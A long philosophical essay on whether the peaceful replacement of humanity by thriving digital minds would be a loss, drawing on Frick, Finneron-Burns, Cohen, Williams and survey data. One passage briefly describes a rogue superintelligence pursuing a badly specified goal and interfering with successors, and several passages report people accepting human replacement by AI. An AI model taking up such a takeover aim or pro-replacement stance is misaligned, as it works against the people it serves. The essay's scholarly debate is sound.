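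A group might instead have rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* explains that some defenders of group rights see the group as a moral entity with a standing like a person's, while others see these rights as shared by the group's members. If people share a right to humanity's continued existence, they can presumably give it up together, though any who want humanity to continue might object. If humanity itself holds the right, it holds it against its own members, since only they can have human children. *Group rights and shared interests* warns that group rights could override individual rights, and a right that people could honour only by having children they do not want is an extreme example.

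Whether humanity as a group could be a victim also depends on what "humanity" means, and Finneron-Burns points out that philosophers have not agreed on this. If it means a community with a shared history and culture, digital minds who inherited these might belong to it, in which case peaceful replacement would only change its membership. If it means *Homo sapiens*, replacement would end the species, but a species is even less likely to have rights or interests than a nation, which can at least make decisions and keep promises.

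## The value of humanity apart from harm to any person

Critics of peaceful replacement can argue that it would be a terrible loss even if it wronged nobody, including the dead and humanity as a group. Johann Frick gives a careful version of this argument in *On the survival of humanity*. He holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that people therefore have a moral reason to keep it going. Because he also accepts neutrality, he cannot explain the loss by counting the happy people who would never be born. He agrees with much of what defenders of replacement claim about children who are never conceived, but draws a different conclusion from it.

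### Why happy lives are the wrong reason

Frick rejects the explanation he calls the Argument from Additional Lives. On this argument, adding a happy life makes the world better, and the longer humanity survives, the more happy lives there will be. People have a moral reason to make the world better, so, all else being equal, they have a moral reason to keep humanity going. Frick sets aside the possibility that a longer human future would greatly increase the suffering of other animals.

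Frick first disputes the claim that adding a happy life makes the world better. He thinks well-being has conditional value: if someone exists, it matters that they fare well, but this is no reason to bring them into existence. The condition is that someone exists, no matter who. Frick illustrates this with an example. In one outcome, Ann has a welfare of 5 and Ben has 3. In the other, Ann has 5, Cara has 5 and Ben never exists. Nobody is better off in the second outcome than in the first, yet Frick calls the second impersonally better because the people in it fare better. He therefore avoids the non-identity problem, but does not hold a narrow person-affecting view.

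The argument also implies that it doesn't matter when people live. Suppose that either a trillion people will live in a single century, spread over many planets, after which humanity will end, or a billion people will live in each of the next thousand centuries. If everyone is equally happy, both futures contain the same number of happy lives, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the second. But few people who worry about extinction would be reassured if the last century had a very large population.

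In a Queen's University abstract, Owen Clifton raises a further problem, about the quality of humanity's future. Most people think losing a utopian future would be terrible, and losing a dystopian one much less bad. But a dystopia with enough people can contain more total happiness, as in the Repugnant Conclusion, so anyone who judges futures only by total happiness should regret losing the dystopia more.

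Someone convinced of the total view will accept all of this and say that the crowded century is just as good. The cases carry weight with people who thought they objected to extinction because of the happiness it would prevent, and who find that this does not account for their objection.

### Final value and what it asks for

Frick defines final value as the value a thing has for its own sake, independently of its usefulness to anyone. Final value is the opposite of instrumental value, and philosophers distinguish it from intrinsic value, which a thing has because of its internal properties. A letter in Darwin's handwriting may be worth keeping for its own sake because Darwin wrote it, even though a perfect forgery would have the same ink and words. So people who think humanity has final value can appeal to its history as well as its abilities. Frick mentions both, pointing to humanity's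 capacities for complex language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history.

Frick's central claim is that someone who cherishes humanity has a reason to see that it continues, but no reason to make it more numerous. He draws on Scanlon's distinction between values we should promote and values we should respond to by respecting and protecting the things that have them. If pleasure is good, more pleasure is presumably better. But a person who loves Venice wants it to survive and need not want a second one. Frick thinks humanity is like Venice in this respect.

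The reason to preserve humanity for its own value fits ordinary judgements about families better than the total view does. When 8 billion people are alive, humanity will survive whether or not a particular couple have a child, so its value gives that couple little or no reason to have one. The reason applies to people collectively. It would become more urgent as births became rare, but even then no couple could save the species alone.

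Frick's reason is also a weaker objection to replacement than it may seem. If humanity shrank from 8 billion to 500 million and everyone flourished, the total view would imply an enormous loss in every generation, whereas on Frick's view there might be no loss. Shiller allowed that a few small communities of humans could remain for diversity. If those communities prospered and kept their art, science and memory, Frick's reason might be fully met, even though digital minds had taken over nearly everything else.

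The remaining humans would have to prosper, though. Frick thinks humanity's value gives people a reason to help it flourish, not merely to see that it "grimly soldiers on". Finneron-Burns infers that Frick should accept that extinction would not be bad if every future human life would be wretched. Frick also describes a world in which each generation starts from scratch, knowing nothing of earlier ones. He thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost in that world, even though the species survives.

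### Trees and forests

Finneron-Burns doubts that Frick can both oppose human extinction and hold that cherishing a thing does not commit anyone to wanting more instances of it. There is only one humanity, she argues, and nobody could make more instances of it, so the second claim must be about individual humans. Respecting the value of humans would then not commit us to creating more of them, and if nobody does, humanity dies out. Frick's principle was meant to avoid a commitment to endless population growth, but it seems to permit the extinction he wants to prevent. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion.

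Finneron-Burns illustrates the problem with the Great Sphinx of Giza. People can respect the Sphinx and want it to last without wanting any more sphinxes. But humans die, so humanity is more like a forest. People who want to keep a forest need not plant other forests, but they do have to plant new trees in it. Finneron-Burns finds no clear answer to how many people it takes to make up humanity. If Frick replies that humanity is something over and above the humans in it, she thinks he must explain how it could continue without new ones.

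Her own comparison suggests an answer. A forester who cherishes a wood replaces the trees that fall, but has no reason to spread the wood over the neighbouring farms. The value belongs to the wood, and the reason to plant comes from what the wood needs to last. Frick can likewise say that humanity's value gives people a reason to create as many humans as its flourishing requires, but no reason to create more. Since this view accepts that humanity needs new people, he does not have to explain how it could go on without them.

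In a note, Frick limits the reason to preserve something to cases where it can survive for a long time with adequate care. An individual human cannot survive much beyond a century, but humanity can. Valuing a person therefore calls for protecting them, while valuing humanity calls for a next generation.

It is unclear how small a population could become and still count as humanity. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman who are just able to feed themselves and have children, but not to rebuild the population. She suspects that most people would think humanity was over. This is a hard question for anyone planning a smaller population, but it doesn't affect the standard case, in which no humans remain.

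Parents need not have children for Frick's reason, which some people may dislike because it seems to treat children as a means of keeping humanity alive. Parents can want a child for the usual reasons, while a government that values humanity makes it easier for them to have one.

### Wanting valued things to last

Frick still has to explain why valuing a thing should involve wanting it to continue. Scheffler, in a 2007 article on immigration and culture that Frick cites, argued that the two normally go together. If a man says he loves his town's old library, but feels no regret when he learns that the council will demolish it and sees no reason to keep it, we doubt that he ever valued it. He could value the library and still decide that the town needs a hospital more, but he would at least be sorry to lose it.

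The philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that people can value some things, such as a concert, without thinking they ought to go on for ever. Frick agrees, and suggests that people should savour such things, whereas they should cherish persons, objects, species and languages. A defender of replacement could try to argue that humanity is also something to savour, since it has had a long run and produced wonderful things, and that the last generation could appreciate it and let it end.

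That proposal would be more persuasive if humanity had a natural end, as a symphony does. A novelist may be right to end a series that she could have continued, but usually because the later books would have been worse. If humans would go on living well, there is no comparable reason to stop.

Lenman makes a more general objection. He argues that, from an abstract, impersonal standpoint, it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears, and he distrusts grand visions of a story that humanity must complete. Since humanity will end at some point, Frick needs to say why later is better. Scheffler's idea gives him part of an answer. Someone restoring a fresco knows that it will eventually crumble, but it would be odd to tell her that she might as well stop now. But this shows only that whoever is alive has a reason to keep humanity going for now. It does not show that it is better for humanity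 to last two million years than one million, though perhaps Frick does not need to show that.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Mogensen groups with Frick, went further in defending what already exists. Cohen was a socialist, but he agreed with conservatives that people have a reason to keep existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something better. He thought that someone who cares only about how much value there is in the world overlooks the things themselves, treating them as containers to be exchanged for slightly fuller ones. He also described a more personal attachment to a worn eraser, which he had owned since he began teaching and would have hated to lose even in exchange for an identical one.

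Frick and Cohen give different answers to Shiller. Frick claims that humanity is worth keeping, but Shiller could agree and reply that the successors would be worth more. Cohen denies that this reply is enough to justify replacing humanity. If humans would live at a welfare of 60 and digital minds at 90, someone who cares about preserving existing valuable things can admit that the digital minds would be better off and still prefer to keep humanity because it already exists. This preference does not require thinking that humans are superior, since that person would have had the same reason to protect digital minds from replacement by humans if digital minds had existed first.

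The people whom Cohen's reason protects in the standard case will all die anyway, and their grandchildren, like the machines, are merely possible. So a defender of Cohen's view has to say that new humans continue something that already exists, while new machines replace it. This distinction seems right for many institutions. A college remains the same college although its students leave every few years, because each intake learns from the one before. Closing it and opening a better one in another city would replace it.

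Cohen thought that a bias towards existing things can give way when the alternative is much better, and he did not extend this bias to existing injustices. This raises the question of how much better the alternative has to be.

### When humanity's value and people's welfare conflict

In *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), the philosopher James Fanciullo criticizes positions like Frick's on this point. He uses the term "additional value" views for theories on which our reasons to prevent extinction come partly from the value of humanity itself, and not only from the welfare of future lives. He argues that these views will inevitably face conflicts between the additional value and welfare, that they cannot resolve these conflicts satisfactorily, and that we should explain why extinction is bad in terms of welfare alone.

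The choice between humans at 60 and digital minds at 90 is one such conflict, at least if humanity's value does not pass to the machines. Frick cannot avoid it by appealing to neutrality, because ten billion individuals will exist either way, and by his example of Ann, Ben and Cara it is impersonally better if those who exist fare better. His view of welfare therefore favours the successors, and only the final value of humanity counts against them. Many people would think humanity's value decides the matter if the choice were between humans at 60 and digital minds at 61, but fewer would if it were between humans at 5 and digital minds at 90.

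The value of humanity can conflict with people's welfare even when no machines are involved. Suppose 100 billion more people will live, either at a welfare level of 80 over the next 1,000 years or at 70 over the next 10,000. If it is good that humanity lasts, the longer future should still be better at some welfare level below 80, even though the people in it have worse lives. If there is no such level, humanity's value matters little except when the two futures are equal in welfare. Finneron-Burns mentions a similar conflict over climate change, where people may have to give up a great deal of their own well-being so that humanity can last longer. She is not sure whether any value of humanity could outweigh large-scale suffering among actual humans.

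Anyone who cares about both fairness and prosperity has to weigh them against each other, usually without a formula, so having to weigh two values is not in itself a defect in the additional-value views. But a proof that every way of weighing leads to verdicts nobody can accept would damage them. Frick is vulnerable here because he aimed only to show that there are reasons to sustain humanity, and he declines to say how weighty they are or exactly what they are reasons to do. He can therefore call peaceful replacement a loss, but he can't say whether that loss is greater than the gain from the successors' extra happiness.

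If welfare alone explains why extinction would be bad, the problems of the crowded century and the populous dystopia return, unless defenders of this explanation find another way to deal with them. The explanation also gives no reason to object to replacement by thriving successors, whose welfare counts as much as ours. A defender of peaceful replacement who holds a narrow person-affecting view cannot simply adopt Fanciullo's conclusion, since he would then have to count the welfare of all the people who are never born.

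### Who would be left to miss it

That defender has a simpler reply to Frick. He may say that things have value because they matter to someone. If the world is left empty, or the successors are machines that feel nothing, nobody remains to whom humanity could matter. Thriving successors might remember us fondly, but by hypothesis they are doing well. On his view, then, the end of humanity is never a loss for anyone.

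The reply assumes that valuing a thing only means wanting to avoid the distress of losing it. Scheffler's asteroid case suggests instead that people who value a thing want the thing itself to exist. If a loss were bad only because people missed what was lost, a vandal could repair the damage by wiping everyone's memory. People also value things that will exist after they die, and they have their reasons now, while they can still act on them, even if nobody will be sad afterwards.

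In a thought experiment that Richard Routley published in 1973, the last man alive sets about painlessly destroying every living thing he can. In a version where he destroys only plants, so that no creature suffers, many people still think he acts badly, although nobody will ever walk in the forests he burns. A person-affecting theorist can answer that we are condemning his character, since only a spiteful or callous man would do it. That explanation is plausible for the last man, but less so for the last generation in the standard case. They need not be spiteful, and they only fail to renew humanity rather than destroy anything, so an intuition about the last man may not carry over to them.

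Suppose that the last generation are unmoved by any of this and sincerely see no point in continuing. Frick's view implies that they are mistaken, because humanity's value gives them a reason to continue whether or not they recognise it. Finneron-Burns describes a more modest alternative, drawing on Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos who does the thinking and creating, but it matters to *us* that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. The critic of replacement then need not make any claim about value from a cosmic point of view. But if the value lies in its mattering to us, it is hard to see what objection remains when it no longer does. The defender of replacement could accept Williams's point and conclude that a unanimous and wholehearted last generation would lose nothing.

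Even on Frick's stronger claim, replacement might still wrong nobody. Contractualists in Scanlon's tradition aim to describe what people owe to one another, and they can allow that people have other reasons too. A contractualist could therefore say that ending humanity violates no one's claims but is still a dreadful thing to do, like burning a Rembrandt one legally owns. Whether to call this "wrong" depends partly on how the word is used. But the absence of a victim would then no longer show that people have no strong reason to continue humanity, so a defender of replacement could not use the argument to settle what people should do.

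### What people say about extinction by sterilisation

If it matters that people care about humanity's survival, it is worth knowing whether they do. An essay in the New Statesman (2020) offers as evidence that most people would despair if extinction were imminent, and that many take part in practices such as philosophy, sport and religion whose meaning depends partly on a history that spans generations. These are reasonable signs that people care, but the despair could also be fear of dying.

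Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a question Parfit had asked to try to separate the loss of humanity from the deaths involved. Participants ranked three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Those who gave the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first, while someone who thinks the end of humanity is a far greater loss than the deaths it involves should choose the second. The experimenters describe people who hold the latter view as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

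They put the question to 1,251 British participants and then to 855 Americans, whom they divided at random into five groups. One group considered zebras instead of humans. Another read that 80% or 100% of the population immediately became sterile, with no mention of anyone dying. The last two groups read about human deaths, one with a reminder to think about the long-term consequences and the other with a promise that survival would lead to a very long and much happier future. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who gave the expected ranking.

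| What participants read | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Humans killed | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) |
| Zebras killed | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) |
| Humans sterilised | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) |
| Humans killed, with a reminder of the long term | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) |
| Humans killed, with a utopian future if they survive | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) |

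In Britain, twice as many people found extinction uniquely bad when it came about by sterilisation rather than killing. In America the rise was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Across both samples, 39% found extinction by sterilisation uniquely bad, against 22% for extinction by killing. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who read about mass death concentrate on the victims, and notice the loss of the future more readily when the victims are less prominent. The zebra results fit this. People seem able to regard the end of a species as a loss beyond the deaths of its members, but are less inclined to do so when the dying are human.

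Most participants in the sterilisation groups still thought the first difference greater, but they may also have seen a further loss in the end of humanity. For example, someone might think that this further loss is as bad as sterilising half the world. Going from nobody to 80% sterilised would then count as 80, and going from 80% to everyone as 20 plus 50, or 70. This person would judge the first difference greater despite believing in a very large further loss.

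Answers on the other side are also ambiguous. A participant who cared only about people now alive could still think the last step, from a fifth of the population being fertile to none, was the worst. If a fifth can still have children, there will be schools, nurses and other people's babies to enjoy, but if everyone is sterile, all of humanity will grow old with nobody younger. The sterilization condition comes closer to peaceful replacement than the others do, but it still differs from the standard case. A catastrophe deprives billions of living people of the choice to have children, whereas the last generation in the standard case chooses to have none.

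The promise of a utopian future had the largest effect. Clifton would expect this, and so would Frick, who wants humanity to survive only if it flourishes. But we can't tell from the experiment which loss moved people, because the text that promised greater happiness also warned that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture. There is a hint in an earlier survey of 183 Americans in the same paper, in which 78% called extinction bad. How bad they thought it was correlated with how good they expected the future to be (0.51), and much less with whether they thought an extra happy person makes the world better (0.22).

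More recent surveys give similar totals. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, while between 21% and 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even without suffering, and worse with it. Most had imagined a violent catastrophe, and even a painless death cuts a life short, so these answers do not show what people would say about the standard case.

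Coleman and colleagues also asked why extinction would be bad. The most strongly endorsed reasons included the pain of those who would die, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the loss of all human progress. Peaceful replacement involves no painful deaths, and whether human progress would be lost depends on what the successors did with it.

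## Whether digital successors preserve what is valued

Suppose humanity's digital successors turn out as their admirers hope. Ten billion of them study physics, compose music, fall in love and look after the archives of the dead, and their lives go better than human lives ever did. Whether anything of value has still been lost depends partly on what "humanity" means, and philosophers who worry about human extinction use the word in different senses.

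Finneron-Burns collects several uses of "humanity" and "human." Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. He sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value, so it might even be very desirable for our descendants to change until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses "humanity" for human beings because they are the only creatures he knows of that respond to moral reasons, but he wants the word to include any new moral agents that people somehow give rise to. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) uses "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants, even non-biological ones, whose moral status is at least comparable.

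On all three definitions, thriving successors could belong to humanity, so the standard case need not end in human extinction. Suffering successors could belong too, since a miserable mind can still be intelligent, respond to moral reasons and matter as much as we do. The definitions differ over machines that feel nothing. Bostrom's includes them if they are intelligent. Greaves and MacAskill's excludes them if moral status requires experiences. Under Ord's, the answer depends on whether such machines can respond to moral reasons or only appear to.

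The choice of definition also changes what people are trying to protect. Greaves and MacAskill argue that what matters most about our actions today is their effect on the far future, largely because so many people could live then. They cite estimates that a civilisation confined to Earth would have about 100 trillion future lives without digital minds, and 10,000 times as many with them. People who work to prevent "human extinction" because of the larger figure are mostly hoping for digital lives, which thriving successors could provide after peacefully replacing humanity.

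### Finneron-Burns's test cases

Finneron-Burns rejects any definition that includes machines. She reaches her own by asking whether humanity survives in four imagined cases:

- Last Man Standing: her case of the one surviving couple who cannot rebuild the population.
- The Stupid Virus: a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, so people live on without complex language, art or science.
- Hell on Earth: a ruined climate or a world tyranny makes every human life wretched.
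- Uploads and AI: no humans remain, but uploaded minds or conscious machines carry on with science, culture and emotional life.

She concludes that "humanity" should mean human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. The table applies each definition to the letter.

| Definition of humanity | One couple left | Nobody can reason | Every life wretched | Only digital minds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
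| All living *Homo sapiens* | Survives | Survives | Survives | Ends |
| Bostrom | Survives | Ends | Survives | Survives |
| Ord | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives if they are moral agents |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives if their moral status is comparable |
| Finneron-Burns | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |

Her definition fits the feeling that something terrible has happened in the first three cases, but only because it counts the things that give humanity its value as part of what humanity is. Suppose a world tyranny makes everyone wretched for 80 years and then collapses, and the next generation flourishes. On her definition, humanity ended and then came back. Bostrom avoids this result by separating the question of whether humanity exists from the question of whether it keeps what gives it value. He thinks a small population living in misery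 would be an existential catastrophe, even though humanity would still exist.

Finneron-Burns also holds that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This does not follow from her definition alone. The definition implies that humanity is over whether the last human leaves behind an empty world or a thriving digital one, but the digital minds might still matter for their own sake.

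She mentions in a note that *Homo sapiens* might one day evolve into another species of *Homo*, and presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in that. If they are right, the objection to replacement must rest on something that children can receive from their parents but digital minds might not, rather than on a change of body.

### What could pass to digital minds

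Scientific knowledge would pass to digital successors most easily, because a proof is just as sound when a machine checks it. Derek Parfit described people who think the sciences, the arts and moral progress matter far more than the sum of happiness. As Finneron-Burns points out, these people should think the Stupid Virus is no better than extinction. By the same reasoning, they should have little objection to successors who do better science than we do.

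Art is more complicated, because much of it depends on the lives of its audience. Digital minds could study a lullaby or a comic song about a hangover carefully and still not hear in it what a tired parent or a hungover listener hears. They might make great art of their own, so the practice of art would continue, but much of humanity's artistic heritage might survive only as an object of study.

Moral agency would survive if the successors could weigh reasons and change their minds. Designers might be tempted to fix the successors' values in advance, but a mind that could never question its designers would only be following instructions. People have often made moral progress by rejecting what their parents taught them. Successors with moral agency could likewise disagree with us, and might come to reject our wish that they remember us.

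Finneron-Burns counts social relationships among the things that may make up humanity. Thriving digital minds could presumably have friends and love each other, but human relationships take much of their character from helplessness in childhood, ageing and death. Copying would also change relationships. If 1,000 copies of your oldest friend all remembered your promise to visit, it would be unclear which of them you had promised to visit. Digital minds might find good answers to such questions, but their friendships would be of a different kind from ours.

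Bodily life is the hardest to carry over. Finneron-Burns supposes that uploaded minds in robot bodies would have no nerves and so feel no physical pain, though they might still suffer emotionally. Without nerves, they would not feel a warm bath either. A simulated body could restore such pleasures, but some pleasures depend on discomfort, as the pleasure of lying down depends on being tired. G. A. Cohen thought something similar about human character. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu 2016) quotes him saying that he would not want to remove all our bad features, partly because they belong to the package that makes humans the particular creatures we cherish.

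Pugh and colleagues reply that people who enhance human nature are trying to improve it, not replace it wholesale. This is a good defence of a drug that slows ageing, but not of designers who start afresh, since they do replace human nature wholesale. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter may answer that the loss is small because a designer can keep every bodily pleasure worth having, but readers who share Cohen's attachment to human nature as a whole will think it large.

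Digital successors could preserve continuity with the past better than some humans would. In an example of Frick's, each generation of humans starts from scratch. Digital minds with our libraries would know far more about us than those people know about their own grandparents. Finneron-Burns reads Ord as treating humanity as something that would remain the same even if different people took the place of everyone who has ever lived, so a complete change of membership need not end continuity with the past.

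But how the successors inherit the past also matters. A child learns to cook from a father who learned from his mother, whereas a scholar may reconstruct a Roman recipe from a manuscript. Digital minds that grew up among the last humans could learn as the child does, while those first switched on after the last human died would have to learn as the scholar does. The standard case allows about 120 years for digital minds to learn directly from humans, if people use the time.

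### Copied minds and minds designed anew

How much of what people value is preserved also depends on whether the successors are copies of human minds or new designs. According to Bostrom, a successful upload would keep the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Torres thinks an upload would be a different person, but could still accept that it closely resembled the original. Uploads would remember their first day at school and the smell of their grandmothers' kitchens. A great deal of human life would therefore be preserved even if none of the people who uploaded themselves survived.

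A newly designed successor can lack what people now value, and may be better off without it. Shiller hopes that designers will leave out humanity's defects, but the more they improve on human beings, the less of human life their designs preserve. Someone who wants successors mainly for their welfare has a reason to prefer new designs, while someone who wants to preserve what people now value has a reason to prefer copies of human beings.

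Systems trained on human writing fall in between. At the New York symposium on worthy successors, a researcher from a large AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be acceptable if no humans survived, because human text had trained the AIs and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. The claim has some merit, since people have put much of what they thought and felt into writing. But most people who ever lived wrote nothing. A system could also learn to write movingly about grief from other people's letters without having lost anyone, whereas a copy of a person would at least begin with that person's experience as well as their words.

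Copies need not stay human, though. A mind that can edit its memories and run 1,000 times faster than a brain might soon be stranger to us than any mind humans would design. Copies might also represent only some of humanity. A biologist at the symposium expected only a select group of people to make it through a merger with AI, and uploads of them would preserve only that group's part of human life.

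Some opponents of AI successors would accept even great changes if they came slowly enough, with each generation descending from the last and approving of the next. Uploads that changed in this way would have a better claim to continue human history than a newly designed AI that resembled us more. But neither would be human by Finneron-Burns's definition, which requires a human body.

### Successors as insurance

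According to Alexandre Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) regard human extinction as a tragedy and propose creating AI successors as a fallback in case a pandemic or runaway climate change causes it. They compare thriving successors with an empty world rather than a human one, so someone who would never choose digital minds over human children could still accept their proposal.

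Erler worries that adopting the proposal would mean accepting extinction too quickly, and that people might do better to spend the same effort on preventing it, including by making AI safe. He also doubts that the plan would work if AI caused the disaster. A rogue superintelligence might well interfere with the successors, since they would need computing power that it could use itself. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might already be in place and able to resist. Erler answers that if people could build a friendly AI strong enough for that, it should also be able to save humanity. He thinks the rogue AI itself would probably make a poor successor, since in the usual scenarios it feels nothing and relentlessly pursues a badly specified goal.

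Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that digital successors might be psychologically continuous with us while having no experiences. Psychological continuity is a chain of connections between a person's beliefs, desires, perceptions and memories at different times. Sleep does not break it, so it does not require an unbroken stream of consciousness. If this continuity is what makes someone the same person, and machines can have beliefs and memories without experience, a person could survive as an unconscious machine. This survival might even benefit the person if knowledge or fulfilled wishes can be good for someone who never experiences them.

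Erler doubts these assumptions, and argues that the benefit would be slight even if they were true. Few people would want extra years in a state like sleepwalking, even to finish a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He similarly doubts the value of a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that make unprecedented advances in science and culture with nobody aware of them.

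He thinks the proposal is stronger if the successors are conscious. If they were also continuous with us, humanity would disappear but its individual members would survive, which he calls a "benign" form of extinction. Copied successors would then differ from newly designed ones on a narrow person-affecting view. If an upload is the same person as the original, a dying woman who uploads herself gains years of life, and this view counts the benefit because she already exists. Creating a newly designed successor would not give her those years. This is a reason to upload the dying, not to stop having children, because a society could do the first without the second.

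### Williams on the human prejudice

Some people would still object to replacement even if successors carried on everything discussed so far. *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an engineered forest with easily climbable trees, glowing mushrooms and no biting insects. The writer thinks it would be splendid but would not want it to replace every existing forest. Even a complete list of the good features of forests does not settle whether to give up the ones we have.

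Finneron-Burns takes the idea that humanity matters to *us* from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who defended this kind of attachment in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) explains that Williams denied there is any cosmic point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe. But they matter to one another, which is why people told that someone is trapped in a burning building send help without first asking how clever the person is.

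Critics such as Peter Singer call it speciesism to value humans for being human, and think we should value creatures for traits such as rationality or the capacity to suffer. Williams replies that if those traits matter because we care about them, then being human matters too, because we also care about that. If the world is "simply better" for containing rational beings, he argues, the critic has brought back the cosmic point of view and imagines that the universe approves of us. The University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* quotes Williams's description of his lecture on the subject, where he says the critics' view involves an attempt to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

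*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, raises good objections to Williams's argument. We would not send the same help for someone in a permanent vegetative state, so traits do seem to matter. A person who values culture can also value it in other animals, so valuing culture need not be a disguised preference for our own species. A critic could add that we can judge suffering to be bad, whoever suffers, without a cosmic observer, just as we can judge that humans matter to us without one. Williams's argument therefore shows that people may value humanity without proving it superior, but it does not show that anyone who values rationality or happiness impartially is mistaken.

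Williams's view weakens some arguments for succession. Faggella told the symposium that people could tie their moral hopes to 23 chromosomes or ask "the cosmic questions". If Williams is right, nobody is in a position to answer those questions. Successionists who say that consciousness ought to spread through the universe are expressing something they themselves value, and they need to give other humans a reason to value it more than they value humanity.

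Williams's theory of reasons makes this difficult for both sides. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already motivates them, including their loyalties and projects. Most people's loyalties could give them a reason to keep humanity going. But a successionist who has thought carefully and still feels no such loyalty may have no reason of this kind, and the humanist cannot claim that the successionist has overlooked a fact.

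### Whether it is mere bias

Williams anticipated the comparison with racism. Grau explains that, in his view, racists usually either discriminate without saying why or offer reasons, such as supposed differences in intelligence, that turn out to be rationalisations. People who favour humans openly treat being human as a reason and feel no need to add a false theory. Julian Savulescu replies that a racist could treat race as a basic reason in the same way. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they must work. But Savulescu's point still matters for whether the preference for humans is justified. An honest racist who gave no further reasons would be no better than a dishonest one, so openness cannot be what makes the preference acceptable. Williams himself allowed that the difference does not prove the preference is free of prejudice.

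Pugh and colleagues try to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable partiality by looking at relationships. If you can save either two strangers at one end of a pier or your brother at the other, you may save your brother. You may not give the same preference to someone merely because you share a race or sex. They infer that partiality is justified only by an attachment that is itself valuable. It is disputable whether shared humanity is such an attachment, though people across the world do share a history and depend on one another. Pugh and colleagues think that even if partiality for humanity is defensible, it can only set limits on human enhancement.

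Preferring humans to digital minds most resembles racism when the preference has victims. If conscious digital minds already exist and people deny them power or legal protection because they are not human, those minds have something like the complaint of any despised minority. But a couple who want a human child instead of a digital mind have taken nothing from anyone. Defenders of peaceful replacement who think that children who are never conceived lose nothing must say the same about digital minds that nobody builds. They therefore cannot consistently accuse people who prefer human births of wronging the successors they decline to create.

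A critic might still find a preference for human children ugly. Someone who urges members of his own ethnic group to have more babies so that the group survives may not wrong any unborn stranger, yet most of us distrust him. Williams accepted part of this comparison. He likened loyalty to one's species to loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group under threat, and acknowledged the lies and violence that often go with such loyalties. But we distrust the nationalist largely because he tends to despise or fear his neighbours. Parents who teach their children Welsh need not think less of English, and people can likewise want human children without despising digital minds.

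To test loyalty to humanity, Williams imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who conclude that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or without us. He thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). Singer answered that he would be on the side that does what is right, even if this required removing our species to prevent much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu thought that people could resist out of self-interest, but that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line.

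Singer's answer is hard to accept partly because the aliens would remove people who want to stay, which doesn't happen in the standard case of peaceful replacement. A closer parallel would be aliens who offered excellent arguments for having no more children. Loyalty would still give people a reason to decline, but those who agreed would not be collaborating in an attack.

Savulescu also imagines that we discover half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably not mind much, and he concludes that species does not matter. Grau replies that the case shows only that the biologists' concept of a species does not matter. He argues that our everyday idea of a human being comes from living with one another, and that our silicon neighbours would still fit it.

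Grau's reply answers the charge that Williams cares about chromosomes, but it also implies that some digital successors could count as human. If neighbours with silicon brains can count because they share our lives, so might digital minds that people raised as children and worked beside. Minds that began in a data centre after the last human died would not count, however much they resembled us. Finneron-Burns, who includes human bodies in her definition, would presumably exclude both kinds of digital mind.

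### Humanist replies in 2025 and 2026

People now have much the same argument in public. At the New York symposium in September 2025, the former US congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that. In 2026, Vox's reporter objected to the idea that people should accept obliteration if a more valuable species could take their place. She argued that value is always value *to* someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

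This argument answers anyone who thinks the cosmos prefers intelligence. But thriving successors would also be valuable to themselves, and once they existed, they could make the same claim just as legitimately. The argument gives humans a reason to want humanity to continue, but no reason to think that a world of happy digital minds would be worthless.

Vox's reporter also thinks that humanism has to say what humans should become. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo urges people to "remain profoundly human". She reads this as a call to use technology to cure diseases but not to augment the species, and finds it insufficient because humans have never stayed the same. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are changing what we pay attention to. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the older humanism, which locates human worth in fixed traits, naive.

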